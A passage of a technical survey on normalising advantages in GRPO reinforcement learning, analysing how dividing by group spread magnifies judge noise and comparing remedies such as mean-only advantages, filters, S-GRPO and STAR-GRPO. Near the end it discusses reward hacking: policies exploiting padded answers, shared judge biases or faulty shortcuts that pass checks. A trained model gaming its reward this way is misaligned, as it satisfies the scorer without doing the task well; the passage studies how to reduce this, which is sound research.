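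Large advantages in all-fail groups show that training is exposed to the problem, but not that it has been harmed. Wang's baseline runs stayed healthy even though they also magnified the small penalty for invalid actions in these groups. Training can also go badly when the advantages are small. In another run, Wang normalised the prediction bonus separately and capped its contribution at 0.1. Advantages in all-fail groups were about 0.07, smaller than in the harmless mean-only run, but success was only 31.2%.

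The share of groups without useful differences between responses may also grow. In Wang's run with groups of eight, the share of all-fail groups rose to 100% as the agent collapsed. A growing share can mean that the tasks are too hard or, for groups in which every response succeeds, that training is working. The growth is more worrying if a minor part of the reward approaches its maximum at the same time.

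Wang turned this into a warning rule for the ALFWorld agent. The rule gives a warning when the agent's choices have become less random, prediction accuracy is at least 95%, and attempts use at least 95% of the allowed steps. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and tested them on three others. The rule gave warnings 73, 53 and 13 steps before the collapse, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs. It relies on features of this environment, so a writing task would need different measures.

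The fourth sign is rapid growth in KL divergence, but this can also happen without finely graded scores. In one run by Li and colleagues with 0/1 rewards, KL divergence briefly reached 263. After a spike in that run, 14% of the recommended titles had the wrong year, but the model recovered within a few hundred steps. KL growth can show that training has become unstable, but finding the cause requires other evidence, such as a comparison of the advantages in narrow and wide groups.

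### Separating noise from narrow scores

Few of these studies measured noise, and none measured an AI judge's noise in the runs comparing training with and without the division. DARLING's researchers assumed that noise was present. Wang used an exact program for scoring and, in one run, random values of known variance. Li and colleagues measured and varied the noise from choosing a respondent, but how finely the scores were graded changed at the same time.

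Weng and colleagues measured their judge's noise in the separate rescoring of 100 prompts described earlier. Adding program checks to the score lowered the rate of sign changes from 18.6% to 11.8%. However, they chose prompts whose sampled responses satisfied different numbers of checkable constraints. Clear differences were therefore probably more common than in ordinary training, where the noise may matter more than these rates suggest.

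A decisive experiment would vary the noise, the fineness of the scale and the divisor independently. It could use a task with an exact, finely graded score, such as the share of 100 unit tests that a program passes, and add an independent random error of known size to each response's score. The same models would then train with group normalisation, batch-level scaling and mean-only advantages of matching average size. Rounding the scores to coarser steps would test whether fineness matters. The exact score would measure the result, and each setting would need several runs because many of the differences above are only a few points.

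The earlier example of a batch with equal numbers of near-tie and spread groups suggests what to look for. The table shows how much of the total squared advantage comes from noise at different noise levels:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Group normalisation | Mean-only or batch-level scaling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.01 | 22% | 0.4% | 22 points |
| 0.05 | 50% | 9% | 41 points |
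| 0.2 | 72% | 61% | 11 points |

The difference between training with and without the division is largest at a moderate noise level. With very little noise, there is little to magnify, and with a lot, even groups with widely spread scores become unreliable. If magnified noise is the main problem, the harm from the division should therefore rise and then fall as the experimenters add noise. If the main problem is instead the extra weight on groups with small score differences, the harm should already appear with exact scores.

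## What the division is for, and ways to change or remove it

Small differences in score can reflect real differences in quality. Suppose a judge scores poems between 0.8 and 0.9 and summaries between 0 and 1, and the poem scores have a tenth as much noise. Both sets of scores are equally reliable, but subtracting only the group mean would give a group of poems a hundredth of the total squared advantage of a group of summaries. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ, gives both kinds of prompt equal weight, which no single divisor for the whole batch can do.

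The division also makes training less sensitive to the scale of the scores. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, warn that if advantages are computed only by subtracting the mean, a large score scale can make gradients explode and a small one can slow learning. The divisor need not be each group's own σ, though. Sun and colleagues use the standard deviation of the whole batch.

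Another reason to divide by σ is that advantages computed by only subtracting the mean shrink as responses to a prompt become more alike. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, trained agents to operate phone apps and saw the share of advantages smaller than 0.01 in size rise from 14% to 48%. However, they were already dividing by σ, so most of these small advantages probably came from exact ties, which the division cannot help. The division keeps updates large only in groups whose scores still differ, which is useful only if the differences are real.

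### The division as a step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more theoretical argument, that dividing by σ adapts the size of each update to the prompt's curvature. Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. A long step can overshoot where curvature is high, so a standard rule for gradient ascent sets the step size to one divided by an upper bound on the curvature.

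The proof covers 0/1 rewards without errors and assumes one correct answer per prompt. If the model gives that answer with probability p, the reward has variance p(1 − p). Ge and colleagues study a simplified model in which response probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. They show that the curvature of the success rate is at most 4X²p(1 − p), where X is a bound on the size of the features. Because p changes during a step, they also bound the curvature in a small region around the current parameters, by

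(5/2) × X² × √(p(1 − p))

This bound is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward, so dividing the gradient by that standard deviation has the same effect as using the recommended step size.

Ge and colleagues then compare how quickly the gradient must approach zero with and without the division. The division multiplies their upper bound on the squared gradient by 5/2 times the average standard deviation over prompts and updates, so it improves the bound when that average is below 0.4. A single prompt's standard deviation is below 0.4 when its success rate is below 20% or above 80%. A better bound does not prove that training is faster, because either method may do much better than its bound.

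The comparison also assumes that different prompts have orthogonal features, so an update on one prompt leaves the success rates on all others unchanged. Ge and colleagues tested this indirectly by measuring the cosine similarity between gradients for 4,950 pairs of prompts. The similarities were close to zero at the start of training but spread out later, reaching a standard deviation of about 0.13.

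The paper also proves a result that does not need orthogonality, but for a different method, IS-GRPO. IS-GRPO picks prompts with probability proportional to σ and then divides their gradients by σ. These two steps cancel on average, so the expected update points in the same direction as with mean-only advantages. This result, which rests on weaker assumptions, therefore does not support giving narrow groups extra weight overall.

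In their experiments, Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, which they split into easy and hard. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on problems of all five difficulty levels from the MATH dataset and tested it on its training prompts. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Advantage | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH level 2 | 7B model, training prompts |
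|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalisation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 85.9 ± 0.6 |
| Batch-level scaling | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 0.6 |
| Mean-only | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 | 86.1 ± 0.6 |

With the smaller model, group normalisation beat mean-only advantages by two to four points, even though all three methods used the learning rate that worked best for mean-only training. The methods performed alike for the first 100 iterations. The gap appeared once success rates began to differ more between prompts, as the theory predicts.

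The larger model showed no clear difference between methods. It could already solve 68% of the prompts before training, which left few groups with both right and wrong answers. In a separate experiment on harder problems, group normalisation led mean-only training by about six points on a maths competition benchmark, but each method was run only once.

These are the best results described so far for dividing by σ, but the rewards were exact and either 0 or 1. Such rewards limit how far the division can favour one group over another. The experiments do not show what happens when dividing by σ magnifies near-ties in finely graded scores.

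### Curvature when most of the variance is noise

Noise makes variance a poor guide to curvature. Random scoring errors average to zero, so they increase σ without changing a prompt's expected score or its curvature. Applying the curvature formula of Ge and colleagues to graded scores gives a bound proportional to the standard deviation of *true quality*. In a near-tie group that standard deviation is smaller than σ, so curvature alone would allow a larger step than the division gives.

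That reasoning assumes an exact gradient, however. With a noisy gradient, a longer step also moves the model further in a random direction. The step with the highest expected gain is the noise-free step size multiplied by the share of the squared update that comes from quality. As a rough estimate, take that share to be SNR/(1 + SNR), the same as for the squared advantages. Leaving out a common factor, each rule would then multiply the mean-only advantages in the earlier near-tie and spread groups by:

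| Rule | Near-tie group (SNR 0.05) | Spread group (SNR 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature alone | 89 | 4.5 |
| Group normalisation | 20 | 4.4 |
| Curvature and noise | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The division is almost exactly right for the spread group but makes the step more than four times too large for the near-tie group. The two values in the last row are equal only because the groups' SNRs, 0.05 and 20, are reciprocals. This coincidence favours mean-only advantages, which use the same multiplier for every group. In general, the best multiplier rises as quality differences narrow, peaks at an SNR of 1, and then falls towards zero, while the division's multiplier keeps rising until it reaches 1/τ. The curvature argument is therefore a reason to magnify small differences, but a weaker one once they are smaller than the noise.

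The orthogonality assumption also leaves out the main harm of noisy updates, which is that they can worsen results on other prompts, as in the recommendation experiments of Li and colleagues.

### How much weight each alternative gives a near-tie

The alternatives differ in how much weight they give the two groups of four responses from the constructed example. Scores have a σ of 0.026 in the near-tie group and 0.198 in the spread group. For illustration, the table uses thresholds of 0.05 and a batch of only these two groups.

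| Method | Advantage | Total squared advantage, near-tie | Total squared advantage, spread | Near-tie share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalisation | (r_i − mean) / σ | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Mean-only | r_i − mean | 0.003 | 0.157 | 1.7% |
| Batch-level scaling | (r_i − mean) / σ_batch | 0.14 | 7.86 | 1.7% |
| Larger ε | (r_i − mean) / (σ + 0.05) | 0.47 | 2.55 | 16% |
| Floor | (r_i − mean) / max(σ, 0.05) | 1.08 | 4 | 21% |
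| Filter | 0 if σ < 0.05, otherwise as in GRPO | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Squared distance | ±(r_i − mean)² / σ_batch | 0.002 | 8.00 | 0.03% |

None of these methods corrects the order of the responses. The filter skips the near-tie group, but the others still give that group's worst response the highest advantage.

### Mean-only advantages and batch-level scaling

Dr. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses mean-only advantages. It also does not divide each response's contribution by its length, so comparing it with GRPO does not isolate the effect of dividing by σ.

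Sun and colleagues give a theoretical argument for mean-only advantages. If training may change the model's output probabilities only slightly, as measured by KL divergence, the expected score rises most when each response's probability changes in proportion to its current probability times its mean-only advantage. This holds for exact scores and one prompt at a time.

The main drawback of removing the division is that groups with small but reliable differences get little weight, as in the poem example. Training may also become too slow, or the penalty for moving away from the reference copy may start to outweigh the reward. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues trained agents with GRPO and Dr. GRPO on four tasks. Peak success rates were within a percentage point on three of them. On the fourth, FrozenLake, a navigation game in which the agent sometimes slips in a random direction, GRPO reached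 70.9% and Dr. GRPO 23.2%. This gap could come from the missing division, the different treatment of length, or variation between runs.

Batch-level scaling, as in REINFORCE++, keeps the relative weights of mean-only advantages but removes the dependence on the score's overall scale. Ge and colleagues compute the batch-wide standard deviation from the raw scores, so it includes differences in average score between prompts. Another option is to subtract each group's mean first and compute the standard deviation from the resulting advantages. For the two groups above, these versions give divisors of 0.21 and 0.14, respectively.

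The choice of divisor matters more when scores are close together in every group in the batch. If the divisor is computed from the mean-only advantages, it shrinks with them, and dividing by it scales the noise back up to full size. A divisor computed from raw scores stays large as long as some prompts have much higher average scores than others.

### A larger ε or a minimum for σ

Developers can keep the division but limit how much it magnifies small differences. A larger ε does this gradually, but it also shrinks the advantages in groups whose scores are far apart. In the table, it lowers the spread group's total from 4 to 2.55. A floor on σ leaves groups above it unchanged and treats groups below it like mean-only groups with a fixed multiplier.

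Both methods require a threshold in the units of the score. A floor of 0.05 on a 0–1 scale is equivalent to 5 on a 0–100 scale, and a floor that suits one judge may be wrong for another. A floor can also suppress real differences if the judge is precise but uses a narrow range of scores.

The threshold must also be well above the noise, because noise widens the spread of the scores. The near-tie group in the example happened to have an unusually small σ of 0.026. With a floor of 0.05, its total squared advantage would average about 2.5 over many scorings with τ = 0.05, or 38% of the combined total for it and the spread group. Raising the floor to 0.1 would reduce that share to 17%. Even a floor of 0.1 may be too low for the judges in the travel-plan experiment, whose noise had a standard deviation of about 0.1 on the same scale.

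Hu and colleagues add two fixed values, 0 and 1, to each group's scores. They developed this to handle exact ties, but it also prevents small divisors. With four real scores between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the enlarged set can't fall below about 0.29.

If the advantages use both the mean and the standard deviation of the enlarged set, the near-tie group gets advantages of +0.43, +0.25, +0.37 and +0.25. The ordering errors remain, but the largest difference between two advantages falls from 2.31 to 0.18. The drawback is that all four responses now become more likely, because their scores are above the new mean of 0.71. That may help when a group of tied responses is good in absolute terms, but it makes training depend on whether the judge's scores are too generous overall.

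### Skipping groups with little spread

A filter removes groups with low spread from the update. With a fixed threshold of 0.05 and τ = 0.05, it would skip the near-tie group in about 71% of scorings. In the other 29%, the group would pass the threshold mainly because the errors were unusually far apart, and it would still receive full-sized advantages. A threshold of 0.1 would skip the group in 99.9% of scorings but would also discard more groups with real differences.

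The *RAGEN-2* filter uses a relative threshold instead. It ranks the prompts in a batch by the variance of their scores and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%. In the example, the spread group alone has 98% of the variance, so the filter drops the near-tie group. Wang and colleagues report these changes in peak success rate, in percentage points:

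| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | +9.0 | −0.4 |
| FrozenLake (navigation) | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| MetaMathQA (maths questions) | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | +2.2 | +1.4 |

The average gain was 2.4 points for GRPO (the paper gives 3.7) and 0.8 points for Dr. GRPO. This difference comes entirely from Sokoban. Over the other three tasks, the average gain was 0.1 points for GRPO and 1.1 points for Dr. GRPO. A smaller gain for Dr. GRPO would make sense, because mean-only advantages already give low-variance groups little weight, but the average over those three tasks doesn't show one.

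To test whether variance indicates useful prompts, Wang and colleagues also trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts in every batch, ranked by reward variance. The agent trained on the highest-variance quarter reached 21.1%, and the agent trained on the next quarter reached 19.5%. The agents trained on the two lower-variance quarters reached 10.7% and 11.0%.

Only part of these gains comes from removing reward noise. Filtering out a low-variance prompt also removes its effect on the model through two other terms in the training objective, one that keeps the model close to its reference copy and one that keeps its outputs varied. Wang and colleagues think these terms push the agent towards generic reasoning when the reward gives little guidance.

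High variance can also come from noise. When Wang and colleagues made the outcomes of moves in FrozenLake more random, the filter helped up to a randomness of 50%, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. At those levels, the variance in a high-variance group came more from luck than from differences in the quality of the attempts. An AI judge that is especially unreliable on some prompts could cause the same problem.

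The filter also needs prompts to differ in variance. In one FrozenLake setting, the standard deviation of the variances was a third of their mean, and the filter lowered performance by five points. In two Sokoban settings, the standard deviation exceeded the mean, and the filter helped. If scores are nearly tied in every group, a relative filter still keeps some groups, whereas a fixed threshold can skip the whole batch.

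### Giving large differences extra weight

Sun and colleagues argue that mean-only advantages are not enough. They train image models with CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and HPS-v2.1, which predicts human preference. Both tend to give very similar scores to images for the same prompt.

Their method, Super-Linear Advantage Shaping (SLAS), drops the division by σ and raises the size of each mean-only advantage to a power above 1:

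A_i = sign(r_i − mean) × |r_i − mean|^(1 + γ)

It then divides by a batch-wide standard deviation. If γ = 1, halving a response's distance from the mean cuts its advantage to a quarter. This reduces the near-tie group's share to 0.03%.

Sun and colleagues compared SLAS with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image models that divides by σ. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger FLUX.1 Dev, and tested them on two benchmarks of how accurately images follow a prompt:

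| Model and benchmark | Before training | DanceGRPO | SLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, UniGenBench++ (short prompts) | 61.08 | 60.64 | 62.60 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, UniGenBench++ (long prompts) | 69.22 | 65.72 | 68.32 |

DanceGRPO made FLUX.1 Dev worse on all three tests, while SLAS mostly avoided the damage. But SLAS improved the GenEval score by only 0.01 over the untrained model and lowered the long-prompt score. Sun and colleagues attribute that drop to short prompts in the training data. The results don't show whether the power is necessary, because SLAS changes the divisor at the same time. Mean-only advantages with batch-level scaling might have worked just as well.

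The power introduces its own bias, because it favours responses that occasionally score very high. Suppose response A always scores 0.50, while response B scores 0.44 in four scorings out of five and 0.64 in the fifth, for an average of 0.48. In a group of these two, B has an expected mean-only advantage of −0.01, which is correct if the judge's errors average zero. With γ = 1, B's expected advantage before scaling becomes slightly positive (+0.0003), so training favours the worse response. Dividing by σ has the opposite bias and can penalise a better response whose high scores are rare.

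### When nearly every group is a near-tie

Mean-only advantages reduce the influence of near-ties relative to other groups, but this helps only if there are other groups. The table extends the earlier batch example, in which every score has τ = 0.05, to batches with more near-ties. It shows how much of the total squared advantage comes from noise:

| Near-tie groups in the batch | Group normalisation | Mean-only |
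|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 77% | 20% |
| 95% | 91% | 49% |
| 99% | 94% | 80% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

When all groups are near-ties, mean-only advantages are small, so updates would also be small with plain gradient ascent. But Adam and its variant AdamW rescale gradients, which restores much of the lost step size. In this example, going from 50% to 100% near-ties makes the typical mean-only gradient about 3.2 times smaller, but once Adam has adjusted, its updates are nearly as large as before.

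The adjustment takes time. Ge and colleagues used AdamW with a common setting that replaces half of the running estimate with recent gradients about every 700 updates. A few batches of near-ties would therefore still produce small steps, but if responses gradually converged over a long run, the steps would not stay small. Adam also averages the direction of recent gradients, so random updates partly cancel. This limits the damage equally well with and without the division by σ.

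The evidence for this problem is indirect. The proof by Fontana and colleagues covers only a constant factor, and Ge and colleagues also say that AdamW largely absorbs such a factor. The claim that training on near-ties would amplify noise when only the mean is subtracted is an inference from how the optimiser works. An experiment could test it by raising the share of near-tie prompts during training and measuring the size of the parameter updates. If the inference is right, developers would need to lower the learning rate or skip uninformative batches as responses converge.

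### Several rewards for one response

The same problem can arise within a single group when developers combine several rewards, such as correctness and style. If they add the rewards before normalising the total, a reward with a wide range can outweigh the others. Methods such as GDPO therefore normalise each reward within the group before adding them. Ge and colleagues describe a similar method, Constrained GRPO, which standardises rewards and costs separately to preserve the intended balance between them.

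Separate normalisation also magnifies a reward that barely varies. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and a noisy judge gives all four nearly the same style score. The advantages are:

| Answer | Correctness | Style | Add, then normalise | Normalise each, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | −0.94 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.79 | −1.06 | −1.96 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.83 | +1.04 | +1.58 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.79 | +0.96 | +0.04 |

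If the rewards are added first, both correct answers get an advantage of about +1 and both wrong ones about −1. With separate normalisation, wrong answer 1 becomes more likely and gets a higher advantage than correct answer 4, because a style difference of 0.06, which may be only noise, outweighs correctness.

Developers can give style a lower weight. At a tenth of the weight, answer 1 would get −0.87. But the lower weight would also apply to prompts where the answers clearly differ in style. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation across the batch avoids this trade-off. This would put both rewards on a comparable scale but keep this prompt's style scores close together, as long as style varies more on other prompts.

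## Estimating the noise and weighting by reliability

Floors and filters depend only on σ, so they can't distinguish small real differences in quality from noise. Suppose a group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scoring noise is τ = 0.01, differences in quality account for 96% of the variance, and the order of the responses is mostly right. If τ = 0.049, they account for only 4%, and the order is close to random. The scores look alike in both cases, so developers need a separate estimate of τ. With that estimate, they can keep dividing by σ and multiply each group's advantages by a weight that reflects how reliable its scores are.

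### The best weight for a noisy advantage

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, derive a weight of this kind for 0/1 rewards. The same steps work for graded scores with additive noise. Let A be a response's normalised advantage, and A* the advantage it would have if the scorer made no errors. The best weight w brings wA as close as possible to A* in average squared error. Both advantages have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so

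average of (wA − A*)² = w² − 2wρ + 1

where ρ is the correlation between A and A*. The error is smallest at w = ρ. Because the noise is independent of quality, the covariance between scores and true qualities is Var(f). Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

w = Var(f) / √(Var(f) × (Var(f) + τ²)) = √(SNR / (1 + SNR))

The weight is 0.22 for the near-tie group (SNR 0.05) and 0.98 for the spread group (SNR 20).

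Without a weight, the average squared error is 2 − 2ρ, or 1.56 for the near-tie group. Skipping the group gives an error of 1. By this measure, group normalisation is worse than skipping a group whenever the SNR is below one third. The *ArenaRL* query has an SNR of at most about 0.23, which is below that threshold. Even the best weight leaves an error of 0.95 for the near-tie group, because it shrinks the advantages without correcting their order.

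This weight assumes that dividing by σ is right when scores are exact, since its target, A*, would then give every group equal influence. Developers who prefer mean-only advantages even with exact scores would multiply those advantages by w² instead. The weighted normalised advantage matches the previous section's rule that combined curvature and noise, although it is derived here without using curvature.

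Since σ² averages Var(f) + τ², the weight also equals √(1 − τ²/σ²), or zero if τ exceeds σ. Developers can compute this from a group's scores and an estimate of τ. The table shows what happens when the true τ is 0.05 but the estimate is wrong, using the long-run average of σ² for each group:

| Estimated τ | Weight, near-tie group | Weight, spread group | Near-tie share of total squared advantage |
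|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 44% |
| 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 29% |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 5% |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.97 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0% |

A noise estimate that is 20% too low gives the near-tie group more than half of the influence it has under plain group normalisation. An estimate that is too high does little harm here, but it would suppress groups whose small differences are real. If a judge scored the near-tie group with τ = 0.0025, its SNR would be 20 and the right weight would be 0.98, but a developer who applied τ = 0.05 to every prompt would give it a weight of zero.

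Small groups add another error because σ² varies from one scoring to the next. Even with the correct τ, and after allowing for the noise that the mean absorbs, the near-tie group gets a weight of zero in about 58% of scorings. In the rest, its errors happen to lie far enough apart to give it a positive weight, often much larger than 0.22. On average, its share of the total squared advantage is about 14% rather than 5%.

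### Scoring more than once

The simplest way to estimate τ is to score each response twice. Half the squared difference between the two scores is, on average, τ². A single group of eight responses gives only a rough estimate, with a typical error in τ of about 25%. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 50 pairs of scores. Developers can pool pairs from many prompts, but only if the noise is similar across those prompts.

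Scoring identical text again can also underestimate the noise. In the travel-plan experiment, scores for exact repeats had a standard deviation 20% to 40% smaller than scores for rewordings. The table above shows that an underestimate of that size leaves near-ties with much of their influence. Rewordings give a more complete estimate, but someone has to write them and check that they preserve the content.

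Two different judges can also provide the pair of scores. Subtracting each judge's group mean from its scores leaves disagreement that reflects both judges' errors, except those they share.

Repeated scores can also reduce the noise. The average of k independent scores has a noise variance of τ²/k, which multiplies the SNR by k. For the near-tie group, and a batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each:

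| Scores per response | SNR | Random pair in the wrong order | Best weight | Judge calls per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 43% | 0.22 | 512 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 37% | 0.41 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1 | 25% | 0.71 | 10,240 |
| 400 | 20 | 7% | 0.98 | 204,800 |

Quality differences are 20 times smaller in the near-tie group than in the spread group, so averaging takes 400 (20²) times as many scores to match the spread group's reliability. Averaging corrects some of the ranking errors, which weighting does not. But if developers average four scores and then divide by σ as usual, the near-tie group still gets a full-sized update, and 83% of it is noise.

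Averaging does not remove scoring bias and can increase its effect. In the earlier example of a judge that adds 0.01 to the longer of two equally good responses, averaging 20 scores per response raises the longer response's expected advantage from 0.11 to 0.47, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias.

### When a right-or-wrong verdict may be wrong

Shen and colleagues' method, S-GRPO, is designed for mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards. A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, or reason well and then state a wrong answer. S-GRPO treats these mismatches as noise that flips each response's true reward independently with probability p. If a share r̄ of the group receives a 1, the estimated true share is

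t = (r̄ − p) / (1 − 2p)

with values outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearest end. Leaving out a small stabilising constant, the weight is

w = (1 − 2p) × √(t(1 − t) / (r̄(1 − r̄)))

This is again the correlation between observed and true rewards. For groups of eight:

| Responses with reward 1 | Weight, p = 0.10 | Weight, p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
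| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The weights are lowest for lopsided groups, where one false verdict changes the advantages most. By Shen and colleagues' formula, a false pass in a group of eight changes the advantages by a total of 5.3 if it is the only pass and 3.5 if it is one of four, a difference of about 50% (the paper gives 60%). If all eight responses are wrong, there is a 38% chance that exactly one passes, at either value of p. However, a single pass can also be the model's first real success on a hard problem, and S-GRPO with p = 0.15 discards that too.

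Shen and colleagues trained three models on 8,500 competition problems. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four benchmarks. The two Dr. GRPO results marked with an asterisk come from an earlier paper.

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3 | 7.6* | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.5 | 53.5* | 56.0 |

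Each of their own figures is an average over the three checkpoints that scored highest on the benchmarks themselves, and S-GRPO had an extra setting to tune. Only the first row compares S-GRPO with a mean-only method under identical conditions.

In a separate test with 20% of the rewards randomly flipped, GRPO learned nothing in the first 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving. The test did not include Dr. GRPO, which also gives lopsided groups less weight, so it does not show that an explicit noise estimate is necessary.

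S-GRPO protects against noise that is independent and equally likely in every response. It cannot account for uneven noise, because it uses the same noise rate p for all responses and prompts. It also cannot detect a wrong answer key that reverses every verdict in a group, since a group of eight gets the same weight with one pass as with seven. If a faulty shortcut consistently passes, and half the responses use it while the rest fail, the group gets the highest weight.

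The right p also has to be found by trial. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did best at 0.15 and the 7-billion-parameter model at 0.10. Setting p to 0 restores standard GRPO, while setting it to 0.25 would also remove the training signal from groups with two passes out of eight.

### Intervals from the reward model

A reward model can itself estimate τ for each response. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one to predict several quantiles of the rating a response would receive, and uses the median as the score. It then applies conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out examples to set the width of an interval so that a chosen share of true ratings, here 90%, falls inside. A wide interval indicates an unreliable score.

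The method converts each width into a noise variance τ_i². It estimates the variance of true quality, s², by subtracting the average of these from the group's observed variance, and keeps the result above a tiny constant. The advantage is

A_i = s² / (s² + τ_i²) × (r_i − mean) / s

When every response in a group is equally noisy, s² + τ² equals σ², so the advantage becomes (s/σ) × (r_i − mean)/σ. This is the standard group-normalised advantage multiplied by s/σ, which equals √(SNR/(1 + SNR)), the best weight derived above. Pan and colleagues state that their formula reduces to standard group normalisation in this case, but the extra weight makes it more useful.

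In the constructed near-tie group, the observed variance is smaller than τ², so s² falls to the tiny constant. If that constant is 10⁻⁶, the worst response's advantage drops from +1.35 to +0.014. In the spread group, the highest advantage falls only from +1.31 to +1.27. The method can therefore protect against noise that affects a whole group equally, if the intervals give the right τ.

As written, the formula for τ_i gives twice the correct value. It divides the full width of the 90% interval by 1.645, but a Gaussian's 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide. This doubling corresponds to the last row of the misestimation table, where the near-tie group's weight falls to zero. Narrow groups with real differences may also lose their influence.

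When some scores are noisier than others, the method fixes only part of the problem. Pan and colleagues give an example of four responses in which a good answer scores 8 and a padded, hard-to-judge one scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. A wide interval for the padded answer's score would shrink its advantage, but the method still subtracts the unweighted mean of 9, so the good answer remains below average and becomes less likely.

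The intervals also do not protect against biased scores that the reward model assigns with high confidence. Their coverage guarantee requires new responses to resemble the calibration data, which becomes less likely as training changes the model that generates them.

Pan and colleagues tested only how well the intervals identify reliable scores. In each of three datasets of rated responses, they selected the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals and measured how much of the variation in ratings the model explained. It explained 54%, 79% and 99%, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best competing methods. They did not train a language model with the new advantages, so their claim that the method reduces reward hacking is untested.

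### Two scores for every response

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, address the problem of the contaminated mean. They score each response twice, once with the training scorer and once with a second scorer called the anchor. If the training score exceeds the anchor score by an unusual amount, the response gets a low reliability weight:

w_i = exp(−λ × max(0, S_i − q))

S_i is the gap between the two scores relative to the gaps expected for trustworthy responses. The weight stays at 1 until S_i passes the threshold q, then falls at a rate set by λ. A training score below the anchor score does not lower the weight.

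The weights first help to determine the group's centre, so an unreliable score has less influence on the advantages of the other responses. The advantage is then

A_i = w̄ × (w_i / ν) × φ_i

where w̄ is the group's average weight and ν the square root of its average squared weight. φ_i is the score's distance from the weighted centre, divided by a scale shared across the batch and compressed to lie between −1 and 1. If every weight in a group halves, w_i/ν stays the same but w̄ halves, so the whole group's advantages halve. A method that used only relative weights would leave them unchanged. STAR-GRPO skips groups with too little total reliability.

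The order of these steps matters. Suppose seven responses in a group of eight are correctly scored 0, and the eighth gets a falsely high score with a reliability of 0.1. If a developer normalises first and applies the weights afterwards, the seven still get an advantage of −0.38 each. With STAR-GRPO, their advantages are at most 0.014 in size.

The reliability weights do little about ordinary noise in near-ties. In one experiment, Tian and colleagues used settings that leave the weight at 1 until the training score exceeds the anchor score by about 0.16. If both scorers are unbiased with τ = 0.05, only 1% of responses have a gap that large. Near-ties lose influence mainly because the method uses one scale for the whole batch, as batch-level scaling does. Averaging the training and anchor scores could also reduce the noise directly, halving its variance if the two are equally noisy. The method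 has a setting for mixing the scores, but Tian and colleagues trained on one or the other.

The thresholds here serve the same purpose as τ. If the developer overestimates how far the two scores normally differ, false high scores keep their full weight. If the developer underestimates this difference, the method penalises ordinary disagreement.

Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring responses against a list of criteria and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, without the list, as the anchor. A third judge, Claude-Sonnet-4-6, took no part in training:

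| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training scorer | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Criteria credited by the training scorer but not by the independent judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The independent judge's score rose while the training score fell, which suggests less reward hacking. But the methods compared also differ in their scale, compression of large scores and skipping of groups, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reliability weights.

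This method can reduce the influence of a bias that appears in the training score but not in the anchor score, but it cannot detect a bias that both share. Tian and colleagues prove that if an error raises both scores by the same amount, no test based on their difference can find it. For example, if two judges both favour long answers, their scores would agree and those answers would keep their full weight.

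### Signs that survive a change in the reward model

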